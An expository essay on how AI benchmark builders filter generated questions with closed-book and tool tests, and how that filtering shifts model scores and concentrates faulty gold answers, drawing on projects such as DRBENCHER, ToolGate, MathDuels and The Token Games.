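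### When solving a question with tools counts in its favour

Other builders run the same two tests but treat success on the second as a reason to keep a question. In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that require FEniCSx, a software package for solving the equations that describe heat, stress and similar physical processes. They reject questions that a model answers without the software and keep those that an agent answers with it, because the agent's success is evidence that the question is clear and has a correct gold answer. Zhao and Raissi use the same rule.

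| Result of the two tests | DRBENCHER | ToolGate and Backtrader-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without tools | discard | discard |
| Solved only with tools | discard | keep |
| Solved in neither test | keep | set aside for review |

The questions that DRBENCHER keeps are therefore the kind the other two projects set aside as possibly broken. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives good evidence that their questions are answerable, but a strong agent with the software will find almost all of them easy. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved 209 of 212 questions that GPT-5.5 had already solved with tools. DRBENCHER's rule leaves room for agents to improve, but the benchmark needs other evidence that its unsolved questions have correct answers.

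The ToolGate project also shows how much the details of a closed-book test can affect the result. GPT-5.5 generated 500 multiple-choice questions with solution scripts, and 478 of the scripts reproduced the proposed answer. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off, then attempted each question three times without tools, and the builders rejected as easy the 260 it got right at least twice. They later found that the correct answer was option C in 43.9% of the questions and that GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its attempts. Its accuracy was 86% when C was correct and 29.4% otherwise. When they shuffled the options, 191 of those 260 no longer counted as easy.

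The builders then screened all 478 questions again with shuffled options. GPT-5.4 solved 127, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 of the remaining 351, which left 256. GPT-5.5, which had written the questions, solved 121 of these without tools at its default level of reasoning, but only 49 with reasoning switched off. So a stronger model that spent more effort could answer nearly half the questions that had seemed to require the software without it. GPT-5.5 solved 130 of the last 135 with the software, and removing two duplicates left 128.

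Chance accounts for part of these removals. A model that guesses among four options will get at least two of three attempts right 15.6% of the time, so random guessing would have removed about 75 of the 478 questions in the first of the new screens. The screen removed 127. DRBENCHER is less affected because its questions ask for a number and offer no options, although a lucky guess can still fall within the 5% tolerance.

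Backtrader-Bench has the simplest rule, with one attempt per stage. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, but a related model, GPT-5.4, filtered them. Of 98 usable questions, GPT-5.4 solved 60 without tools and the other 38 with them, which left none for human review. When Zhao and Raissi later gave those 38 questions to GPT-5.5 without tools, it answered 60.5% correctly, so using GPT-5.5 as the filter would probably have discarded many of them.

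### Testing whether a question needs its source

Some closed-book filters are meant only to check that a question needs its source, not to make a test harder. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand body movements in video filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,928 multiple-choice questions from written descriptions of the videos. Four models, including Gemini, then answered them without seeing the video. *SOMA* removed the 1,801 questions (45.9%) that at least two of the models got right.

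The prompt told the four models to guess if they had to. If all four had guessed at random among four options, at least two would have been right on 26% of the questions. So a large part of the 45.9% may reflect luck, although the rest suggests that many questions did give away their answers. The rate was 62.4% for questions about posture, which common sense can often answer, and 30.8% for those about what happened after a particular repetition of an event, which is close to the rate for guessing. Removing questions that the models got right by luck discards some good ones but doesn't make the remaining ones worse.

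*RECON* (2026), which tests how well agents remember and combine information from long case files, avoids some of this waste. It asked three models to answer without the case file and to abstain when they were not confident. This filter removed only 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap, but letting models abstain makes a correct answer better evidence that they didn't need the case file.

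Questions that pass such a filter can still be easy. In the SOMA evaluation, the best model scored 74.6% on questions about which hand a person used when it had access to the video. Benchmark builders who also want hard questions may need a second filter, as in *OfficeQA Pro*.

*DR PIXEL* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which part of a source a question needs. Its questions are about scientific papers, and each is labelled with the kind of evidence that answers it: text, a table, a figure or an equation. For a question about a figure or table, a model that can search only the papers' text must still fail after four rounds of searching. If the model succeeds, the builders drop the question because it didn't need the figure or table. For a question about text, the same model must succeed, because a failure suggests that the label is wrong.

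Before these tests, Hu and colleagues separate memory from guessing, which DRBENCHER's closed-book stage treats as one. Of every 1,000 questions the generator drafted, 219 reached this point. A model without tools could answer 70 of them from memory, which left 149. The next filter removed questions that a model can answer without having seen the paper because the answers follow from general expectations about machine learning, for instance that a paper's proposed method beats the older ones or that more data helps. Only about 34 passed, so a filter for memorised facts alone would have missed most of the questions that these two filters removed. The tests for figures and text then reduced the 34 to about 23, and human reviewers rejected roughly half of the questions they examined.

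Earlier in the process, Hu and colleagues also give a model the evidence for each question and keep the question only if the model answers correctly. Together with the closed-book tests, this shows that a question is answerable with its source and hard to answer without it. DRBENCHER's algorithm never gives the generator the right Wikidata entry during filtering to see whether it can then reach the gold answer. A failure in the tool stage could therefore mean that the generator didn't find the entry, made a mistake in the calculation, or answered correctly when the gold answer was wrong.

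## How can a model write a question it cannot answer?

Every question in a benchmark needs a gold answer, so when the generator can't solve a question, the answer has to come from somewhere else. A test made only of questions the generator can solve seems to be limited to the generator's own level. Li and colleagues write that, because of this limit, questions a generator produces without help can't measure a stronger model.

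A model can write a question it cannot answer because, while writing, it has information or some other advantage, such as extra time, that it lacks when it takes the test. "Cannot answer" therefore means that the model cannot answer the question under test conditions.

### What a generator writes from memory

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) introduces LM-Examiner, a test deliberately limited to questions that the model writing them should be able to answer. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions from memory, ten in each of 1,000 subject areas, and then marked other models' answers. In a pilot study, GPT-4 had misjudged 18 of 100 answers to questions from an existing dataset, so the researchers instructed it to ask only about things it understood thoroughly. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the new questions and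 found them all correct.

The questions were also very easy. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of them, and on 97.7% of those that only required remembering a fact. Vicuna-13B, a small open model made by further training LLaMA-13B on conversations, got full marks on 96.5%. LLaMA-13B itself got full marks on 29.5%, or 54.3% when given five worked examples. Since the two models share most of their knowledge, much of that gap probably reflects how well they phrase an answer.

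Li and colleagues tested the limit directly. They had AutoBencher's generator, GPT-4 Turbo, write economics questions without the Wikipedia articles it normally works from.

| Economics questions | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, written by people | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| AutoBencher without articles | 0.0 | 0.004 |
| AutoBencher with articles | 0.321 | 0.026 |
| AutoBencher with articles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generator | 0.591 | 0.034 |

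When the questions were written without the articles, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus answered all of them correctly, and the median model scored about 95%. These questions were easier than the human-written ones AutoBencher was meant to improve on. The separability of 0.004 doesn't fit these scores, because with two of 17 models at 100% and a median of 95% it would have to be at least 0.01. But the difficulty result doesn't depend on that figure. Nor can the rise in difficulty to 0.321 with the articles be explained by errors in the answer key, since only about 3% of the economics questions had a wrong gold answer. The experiment covered only economics, but it is good evidence that the articles supplied most of the difficulty in that subject.

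The last row suggests that the choice of generator still matters when the generator has documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a much harder test than GPT-4 Turbo, but the search may have settled on a different topic, which could also explain the difference.

Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored over 97% on LM-Examiner but about 60% on their own datasets. In their full results, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 60% in economics, 51% in history and 42% in science, so the gap is larger than they say.

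### Where the writer's advantage comes from

The simplest advantage a question writer can have over the solver is a document, like the Port Ellery yearbook. Researchers use the same arrangement to train models. In *SPICE* (2025), one model alternates between a challenger, which reads a web document and writes a question about it, and a reasoner, which sees only the question. *SPARK* (2026) explains that when the writer and the solver share the same knowledge, neither can learn much from the other, a problem it calls the "information symmetry bottleneck". *SPARK* uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, instead of documents.

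A generator can run code to get answers that it could not reliably work out in text. For example, one line of Python multiplies 483,917 by 629,358 and returns 304,557,035,286, while a test-taker without Python has to do the long multiplication step by step. AutoBencher's mathematics questions rely on this advantage, as do the questions that Lee and colleagues built for DRBENCHER.

AutoBencher translates its multilingual questions from English, which gives the generating model an advantage because models tend to reason best in English. A test-taker that could answer a question about inflation in English may misread it in Telugu. However, the translation system is itself a language model, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unreliable for languages with little training text. The method therefore fails for the languages in which models are likely to be weakest.

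The generator can also choose the answer first and build the question from it. Multiplying the primes 8,009 and 9,007 takes one step, but a test-taker asked to factor 72,137,063 has to search for them. Similarly, DRBENCHER starts from Mount Fuji and looks up when it last erupted, while an agent has to identify the mountain from the eruption. Li and colleagues suggest a broader version for future work, in which a generator browses at random, notes facts and then writes questions about them, because finding a particular fact on demand is harder.

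Benchmark builders can use extra computing time to get a gold answer even when the generator usually fails. Suppose it solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary. In 50 attempts, the right answer will come up about 20 times and each wrong one only a few times, so the builders can use the most common answer as the gold answer. DRBENCHER's closed-book stage would still keep this question 63% of the time. But if the generator tends to make the same mistake, the most common answer will be wrong.

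*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses computing time in another way, to check a fast solution against a slow one. Its generator writes a programming-contest problem with both a fast solution and a brute-force one that tries every possibility. To count pairs of numbers with some property, the brute-force program checks 45 pairs in a list of ten but about 20 billion in a list of 200,000. It is too slow to win a contest but unlikely to be wrong, so AutoCode compares the two programs on small cases and rejects the problem if they disagree. The fast solution was correct for 86% of problems before this check and 94% of those that remained. The check removed 27% of the problems, which implies that it discarded more problems with correct fast solutions than with wrong ones.

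*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) uses no gold answers. Language models write the rules of new games, and a tested model's score is how often it beats agents trained to play them. The computing time spent training the agents replaces an answer key.

Models can also write harder questions by spending more effort on the question itself. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), language models compete by setting each other mathematics problems. When four strong models wrote problems in a single step, solvers failed 5.1% of the time. This rose to 9.5% when the same models first wrote their own instructions for producing a hard problem, and to 25.0% when they also revised the result to make it harder. None of the models writing problems had documents or code, so the limit Li and colleagues describe is less strict than it sounds.

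Finally, a model can write a sound problem that it cannot solve. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of their generated problems were solvable by people or other models but not by the generator. In the MathDuels contest, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98, which almost all the other models found. In such cases the generator has no advantage over the test-taker, and the benchmark's builders have to get the right answer from a person or another model.

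### How far the advantage reaches

Hidden documents mainly produce questions about facts that few models remember. One of AutoBencher's science questions asks how far below normal the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 is in buried organic matter. The generator copied the gold answer, 2.0 to 2.5%, from an article. A test-taker that reasons better is not much more likely to know it, so a set of such questions can be very hard without testing difficult reasoning.

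Having the source document doesn't determine how hard the questions will be. Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers with Wikipedia open to write challenging questions on the topics AutoBencher had selected. The crowdworkers had the same kind of advantage as the generator, but their questions were roughly half as difficult. Difficulty was 0.130 in economics, 0.268 in science and 0.269 in history, compared with 0.321, 0.475 and 0.440 for the generator's questions. The generator may have picked more obscure details, and some of its questions may have been unclear.

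A model that uses a tool to write questions has less of an advantage when the test-taker has the same tool. An agent that can open Wikipedia could look up the carbon ratio, and one with Python could quickly factor 72,137,063. Most of the difficulty in AutoBencher's history, economics and science questions would probably disappear for an agent with such tools.

In MathDuels, giving Python to the solvers lowered their failure rate from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty did not come from calculation. When the models writing the questions had Python too, the rate was 21.8%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the mathematics and that tools can't inflate it. But the solvers also had Python in this comparison, so it doesn't show what question writers could do with a tool that the solvers lack.

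A question built backwards from its answer is more likely to stay hard when the solver has the same tools as the writer. For example, Python can easily multiply two large primes, but if they are large enough, it can't factor the product in any reasonable time. In DRBENCHER's tool stage, the generator's remaining advantage is that it started from the right database entry. The size of this advantage depends on how easily a search engine can lead from the clues back to that entry.

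Even with a good way to check answers, the problems may be hard only in a narrow sense. Zhou and colleagues report that models mostly combined known algorithms into problems that depended more on specialised knowledge and complicated implementation than on clever observation. Expert programmers found novel or creative ideas in only 23% of the problems that passed the check.

### Contests in which the author must know the answer

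In 1535 the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each deposited thirty problems with a notary and tried to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Such duels required a proposer to be able to solve his own problems, whereas a self-filtering benchmark discards the questions its generating model can solve.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) applies the duelling rule to 18 language models. Each puzzle is a short Python function, and a model solves it by finding an input that makes the function return "true". The model that writes the puzzle loses the round if it does not supply a working input. If it supplies one and its opponent fails to find one, the writer wins the round. If both succeed, neither scores.

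Across 12,852 puzzles, the authoring model's own solution failed 28.2% of the time, the opponent solved the puzzle 55.6% of the time, and the authoring model won the remaining 16.3%. Many of the failures were calculation errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, set a puzzle based on the equation u² − 61v² = 1 and had the theory right, but lost the round because it multiplied two large numbers incorrectly.

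More reasoning helped models write puzzles that were valid and hard to solve. GPT-5.5 won 38.2% of its rounds as author at its highest reasoning setting and 9.5% at a low one. Most of this difference came from faulty solutions, which spoiled 9.7% of its puzzles at the highest setting and 66.4% at the low one. Its valid puzzles were also harder at the highest setting, where opponents failed 42.3% of them, compared with 28.3% at the low one.

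MathDuels has a looser rule. Each of 19 models writes 30 problems with answers, and the other models try to solve them. If any solver's answer differs from the author's, a verifier (GPT-5.4) reads all the answers, decides whether the problem is sound and marks one answer as correct. An author that answered its own problem incorrectly can still earn credit for it, but no more than the average for the problems it answered correctly.

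Most of these problems, written without documents or other privileged information, were easy. Every solver succeeded on 39% of the valid ones. Stronger models tended to write harder problems. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those by the other 17. (Xu and colleagues count 275 problems by the two newest models, but at 30 each they would have written only 60, so the exact rate is uncertain.) But being a good solver wasn't enough, since Grok 4.20 ranked in the upper half as a solver and last as an author.

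The three rules give different guarantees.

| Rule | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-filter | The generator failed often enough under the test's conditions | Whether the gold answer is correct |
| The Token Games | The author's answer works | Whether the puzzle is hard |
| MathDuels | The verifier accepted the problem, or every solver agreed with the author | Whether the verifier or all the models made the same mistake |

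A puzzle by Grok 4.20 illustrates the difference between the first two. The solver had to find a number that equals zero and gives a negative result when 1 is divided by it. The intended answer was −0.0, which computers distinguish from ordinary zero, but Python raises an error when dividing by either, so no input works. Grok lost the round under the duelling rule. A self-filter that ran each attempt through the function would have kept the puzzle, because no attempt could succeed.

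Builders can combine the two rules by requiring the model that writes a question to supply a working answer, then testing whether the same model can find one without its notes. Henniger and Poesia ran this second test to check that the puzzles were solvable. In a fresh session, the models solved 90.0% of their own valid puzzles, so a self-filter based on one attempt would have kept about 10%, all with proven answers. Opponents had solved roughly half of the puzzles that their own authors failed. The exception was GPT-5.4, the strongest author, which failed 115 of its 670 valid puzzles. Opponents had solved only 16 of those 115 during the duels.

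This combination works only when a program can check the answer, which rules out most questions about history or economics. It also doesn't ensure that a solver can reach the answer by reasoning. The strongest authors favoured puzzles based on ciphers and hash functions, which scramble an input in a way that is hard to reverse. An author can scramble a secret input and ask for the original, and a solver may have no better method than guessing. Some of these puzzles can be solved from memory. GPT-5.5 built one from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, whose solution was one number out of about four billion, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling the published value.

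## How much harder does filtering make a test, and what does a low score mean?

Removing the questions that the generator can solve makes a test hard for the generator, but the test may become much harder, slightly harder or no harder for another model, depending on how often the two models fail the same questions. The other model's score on the filtered test is its chance of solving a question that the generator failed.

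### Two equal models and 1,000 questions

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 sound questions. Models A and B each solve 700 of them, including 600 that both solve. The builders use A as the filter model, with one attempt per question, and discard the 700 that A solved. B solves 100 of the remaining 300, so it scores 33%. A scores zero on the same 300, although the two models tied at 70% before filtering.

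In general, let a be the share of all the questions that A solves, b the share that B solves, and c the share that both solve. Then:

B's score after filtering = (b − c) / (1 − a)

Here that is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.7), or 33%. The next table keeps both models at 700 and changes only the overlap.

| Questions that both solve | Kept questions that B solves | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (the fewest possible) | 300 of 300 | 100% |
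| 490 (unrelated failures) | 210 of 300 | 70% |
| 600 | 100 of 300 | 33% |
| 700 (identical failures) | 0 of 300 | 0% |

Suppose model A writes a test and discards the questions it can solve, and model B scores 70% before this filtering. If their failures were unrelated, B would still score 70% afterwards, and the test would look hard only because A had failed the remaining questions. B's score falls to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, or that some questions are hard for models in general.

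Real models share many failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of test results. On average, the two models in a pair gave the same answer to about 69% of all questions. They gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both missed and about 24% of the questions at least one missed. These rates imply that a typical model gets about 71% of all questions right, but only about 43% of the questions the other model misses. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over very different pairs, but it suggests that filtering with one ordinary model would substantially lower another's score.

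When Phang and colleagues filtered existing datasets, stronger filter models lowered the score of every model tested. On two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filters brought all the models' scores down to between 35% and 45%, while guessing would score 33%. When scores are this close together, a few questions can change a model's rank.

### Why the filter model scores above zero

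Model A scores zero only if the builders reuse the attempts that the filter already counted. On fresh attempts, it will solve some of the kept questions, because the filter kept some only because the model was unlucky the first time. In the earlier pool, 800 questions had a solve rate of 0.7 and 200 had a solve rate of 0.1. After ten attempts at each question, about 38 of the first group and 200 of the second remain. On a new attempt, Model A would solve about 27 of the 38 and 20 of the 200, for a score of about 20%, compared with 58% on the whole pool.

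*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a test that people wrote and models screened. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", because screening removed questions that existing models could answer. The first models they list still scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text-only questions). They attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes close to zero are weak evidence of progress. A model that moves from 3% to 5% may have learned something or just been luckier on questions it could already solve sometimes.

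Filtering can even push the filter model's score on a multiple-choice test below chance. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, worked with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and discarded every item that it got right at least five times. Haiku's accuracy with the question hidden was 38.3% on the full set and 20.4% on the 8,128 items that remained, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its score fell below chance because the filter had removed many items on which its preferred option was correct and kept those on which it was wrong.

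GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the 8,128 kept items with the question hidden. The filter was meant to find items that give away their answers, and the kept items looked clean for Haiku but not for GPT-5.6. So whether a set of questions is "hard" or "clean" depends on the model being tested.

### What six models scored on DRBENCHER

Lee and colleagues tested six models on the 268 DRBENCHER questions that human reviewers had accepted as valid. Each model answered every question three times, and its score is the average of the three runs. They prompted the models for both the name of the person, place, company or other entity that the clues describe and the final number. They then sorted each model's failures by cause, counting a question as failed if the model got it wrong in most of its runs.

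| Model | Entity named | Answer correct | Failures: wrong figure | Failures: wrong calculation | Failures: wrong entity | Failures: wrong figure or formula, unclear which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 20.1% | 64.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4% | 18.4% | 45.5% | 0.5% | 22.1% | 32.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.5% | 17.9% | 51.8% | 19.6% | 25.9% | 2.7% |
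| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 10.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8% | 10.0% | 38.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.6% | 6.8% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 17.9% |

The first three models are statistically tied. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right entity in 86% of its attempts but got the number right in only 20%. Of its 214 failures, about 137 came from a wrong figure, such as a company's revenue or a city's area, and about 30 from naming the wrong entity. Wrong figures were the largest category for five of the six models, while Qwen failed slightly more often at identifying the entity. The share of pure calculation errors is less certain because the models' written reasoning often didn't show whether the figure or the formula was wrong, as in almost a third of Gemini's failures.

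Accuracy also falls as the complexity score rises, that is, as questions involve more entities and look-ups.

| Entities | Look-ups | Questions | Average accuracy of six models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 137 | 18.8% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 54 | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 or more | 2 or more | 77 | 7.4% | 10.0% |

Some of this decline comes from differences in the mix of subjects at each complexity level. Security questions are the hardest, with an average accuracy of 1.6%, and most of them have high complexity scores. If each level had the same mix of subjects as the whole test, the three averages would be about 19%, 14% and 10%, although a few of the groups behind these figures contain only three or four questions. Complexity hardly matters within finance. The six models averaged 6.0% on the simplest finance questions and 4.8% on the most complex, compared with 34.7% and 37.5%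 on the simplest questions in biochemistry and history. Finance is hard at every level in Lee and colleagues' own breakdown, although they write that complexity largely explains the low scores in finance and security.

### Whether the test-takers had tools

gpt-oss-120b had tools during filtering, but the description of the final evaluation doesn't mention them. The evaluation prompt instructs the model being evaluated to think step by step and then state the entity and the number, and responses are limited to 8,192 tokens each.

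Lee and colleagues do not say outright that the six models worked without tools, but that is the most likely reading. Their explanation for the weak results in finance and security also supports it. They suggest that company filings and databases of software flaws are rare in training text, which would affect a model answering from memory much more than one that could look them up.

If so, the 20% is a closed-book score on questions designed for agents. Suppose a question identifies a shipping company only by three facts, and the answer is how fast its revenue grew between 2022 and 2024. An agent can identify the company, open two annual reports and divide one figure by the other. A model without tools has to recall both revenues accurately and do the division unaided. If it gets the figure wrong, the error goes in the failure table under what Lee and colleagues call "property retrieval",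 which here would mean recall from memory. The result would show that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises many entities without remembering their exact statistics, which is unsurprising, but not how well it does research.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 54 questions correctly in most of its runs, apparently from memory, although gpt-oss-120b had failed at least six of ten attempts at each of them with a browser and Python. The larger model may happen to know some of these facts. gpt-oss-120b may have failed other questions because a search went badly or a page didn't load, in which case the filter kept questions that another agent would find easy.

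### Filter, task and scoring rule

At least three things hold DRBENCHER's scores down, and the published results do not measure them separately.

The filter removed questions that gpt-oss-120b could solve, and the conditional formula implies that this lowered other models' scores to the extent that they succeed on the same questions. The size of the effect is unknown because Lee and colleagues report no score for the unfiltered questions. They also report no score for gpt-oss-120b on the final 268 questions, which would be a useful baseline because a filter model can itself reach 20% on fresh attempts, as in the example above. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 did better on these questions than gpt-oss-120b.

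The task would be hard even without a filter. A model has to name an entity from three clues, recall one or two exact figures and apply a formula, and an error in any step makes the answer wrong. If a model identifies the entity 86% of the time, then knows the figure 40% of the time and calculates correctly 80% of the time, it gets about 28% of the questions right. (The last two rates are invented.) Scores differ widely between the five subjects even though all of them went through the same filter, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task. These differences aren't conclusive, because the filter may have removed many history questions and few about finance.

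The scoring rule is also stricter than the filter's, with a tolerance of 2% for most questions instead of 5%. If a filing gives revenue of 10.0 billion dollars, an answer of 10.3 billion would be correct under the filter's rule but wrong in the final evaluation. Models that answer from memory probably make many errors of this size, since they tend to produce rounded or slightly outdated figures. A stricter rule is reasonable for an agent that can look up the exact value, but it lowers a closed-book model's score more.

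Researchers could separate the three causes with a few more runs. Rescoring the saved answers at 5% would isolate the effect of the scoring rule without new answers from the models. Giving the six models the filter's browser and Python would show how much of the difficulty comes from recall. Testing them on a random sample of questions taken before filtering would measure the effect of the filter.

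### What a low score supports

A low score on a filtered set shows that the model fails on some sound questions, provided that people have checked them, as they did with these 268. Researchers can study those failures even if such questions are rare. A developer who reads the 137 or so cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a wrong figure could see whether it tended to recall an older value, confuse two companies or make up a number, and whether access to a browser corrected the error.

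The same score cannot show how often the model fails in the domain, because the filter has changed the mix of questions. Its accuracy on the whole pool is a weighted average:

pool score = share kept × score on kept questions + share removed × score on removed questions

Suppose a model scores 20% on the kept questions. If the filter removed 90% of the pool and the model solves 95% of what it removed, the model scores 87.5% on the full pool. If the filter removed only 10% and the model solves half of those, it scores 23%. A reader who sees only the 20% can't tell whether the model fails one question in eight across the full pool or about three in four.

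Humanity's Last Exam gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 of the resulting questions got past the screening models. So fewer than one attempt in five succeeded, even though experts were trying to write questions that models would fail and there was prize money for the best ones. Contributors may have resubmitted revised versions of the same question, so there may have been fewer than 70,000 separate questions. Still, GPT-4o's 2.7% on the finished exam doesn't mean that models of its time failed 97% of the hard questions experts could think of.

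### What the removed questions would add

Comparisons between models need the removed questions too. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the weighted average for the difference between two models. If W is the share of questions removed, then:

difference on the pool = (1 − W) × difference on kept questions + W × difference on removed questions

In the example of 1,000 questions, W is 0.7. B leads A by 33.3 percentage points on the kept questions. On the removed ones, A solved all 700 and B solved 600, so B trails by 14.3 points. The two weighted differences cancel (0.3 × 33.3 − 0.7 × 14.3 = 0), so A and B tie on the full set, which the filtered test doesn't show.

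The formula also gives the size of the hidden difference needed to overturn a result. B's lead disappears if its advantage is 33.3 / 0.7, or about 48 points, smaller on the removed questions than on the kept ones. This threshold falls as a filter removes more questions. Even if a builder publishes only W, readers can therefore judge whether a difference that large is plausible, but someone has to run the models on the removed questions to find out whether it exists.

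*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, reports separate scores for 437 questions filtered with GPT-3 as the target and 380 unfiltered ones. The unfiltered questions were an addition, not the pool the filtered ones came from, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Ovcharov came closer by scoring models on both the kept and the rejected items from one examination. With the question hidden, eleven of twelve models got 51.8% to 78.9% of the rejected items right, and each did clearly better on those than on the kept ones. This is direct evidence that Haiku's filter rejected items that other models could also guess easily, which scores on the kept items alone could not have shown.

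Self-filtering already produces part of this information. In DRBENCHER, gpt-oss-120b attempts every valid question ten times without tools, so its closed-book score on the pool is available without further runs. Its score with tools on the pool is missing because the questions it answers from memory never reach the tool stage. Other models would need new runs, but a random sample of the removed questions would be enough. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

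Even a score on the whole pool describes only the questions the generator wrote. DRBENCHER's pool, for example, leaves out very obscure places from the start. Such restrictions are common. Justin Li examined ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommending products and predicting links between facts, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were drawn from. The documentation of five did not fully describe the restrictions. Estimating how often an agent fails at real research requests would require an unfiltered sample of those requests.

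## How many of the surviving questions are faulty?

A question with a wrong gold answer, like the Port Ellery question with the miscopied figures, usually passes a difficulty filter because the filter marks correct answers as wrong. Filtering removes mostly valid questions, so the share of faulty ones rises.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong gold answers. The filter model solves 90% of the 950 valid questions, and the builders discard those 855. That leaves 95 valid questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 34.5%.

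In general, let e be the share of faulty questions before filtering, and s the chance that the filter model solves a valid question, which removes it. Then:

faulty share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

The denominator is the share of all questions that the filter keeps.

| Faulty before filtering | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
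| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% | 91.7% |

A stronger filter model makes the test harder but also raises the share of surviving questions that are faulty. If the model fails 5% of the valid questions instead of 10%, the generator's error rate has to fall by about half to keep that share the same.

AutoBencher doesn't discard individual questions, so the formula doesn't apply to the 5% error rate that crowdworkers found in its datasets' gold answers. Its search can still favour errors, though more mildly, because a topic also looks difficult when the generator records many wrong answers for it.

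The formula assumes that a faulty question never counts as solved. That is too strict for some faults. An ambiguous question may have two defensible answers, and the filter model may happen to give the recorded one. If r is the chance that a faulty question counts as solved, the formula becomes:

faulty share after filtering = e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − s))

When r equals s, filtering leaves the faulty share unchanged. When r is higher than s, filtering lowers it.

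### When the generator repeats its own mistake

A self-filter can have a high r if the generator supplies the gold answers from memory. Suppose it writes a question about which planet has the most known moons and records Jupiter as the gold answer, although the correct answer is Saturn. It will probably answer Jupiter again in a fresh session, so the filter will remove the question as too easy. A filter model that correctly answered Saturn would be marked wrong, and the faulty question would stay in the benchmark.

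With e at 5% and s at 90%, the faulty share after filtering is 9.5% if the generator repeats 80% of its mistakes, and 2.6% if it repeats 95% of them. But the filter only catches mistakes that the generator makes consistently. If the generator can solve a question but records the wrong answer once, its later attempts will be correct, the filter will count them as failures, and the question will stay.

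Gold answers from databases or code don't have this property, because there is no reason to expect the generator to make the same errors. If a database holds an outdated revenue figure, a generator with a browser may find the newer one and be marked wrong on all ten attempts, so the question stays in the test. DRBENCHER is in this group, since Lee and colleagues never use a model's output as a gold answer.

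They also ran the filter with a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, and the gold answers matched on all 89 questions that both filters kept. They take this to confirm that an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the filter model. But the program computes each answer before filtering begins, so the answers would match whether they were right or wrong. The filter model can still change how many faulty questions end up in the test.

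### What reviewers found in DRBENCHER

Lee and colleagues recruited seven annotators experienced in evaluating question-answering systems to check the 354 questions that remained after all the filters. For each question, the annotators saw the gold answer, the code that produced it, the entity it referred to and the supporting Wikipedia articles. They judged whether the clues led to the right entity and whether the question was clear and free of false statements. The first author then settled the final verdicts, and 86 questions (24.3%) counted as faulty.

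| Subject | Questions | Stale or wrong data | Ambiguous | Hallucinated clue | Wrong entity | Misplaced property | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 104 | 22 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 33.7% |
| Biochemistry | 53 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 30.2% |
| Security | 48 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 27.1% |
| History | 73 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15.1% |
| Geophysics | 76 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 14.5% |
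| All | 354 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 9 | 4 | 24.3% |

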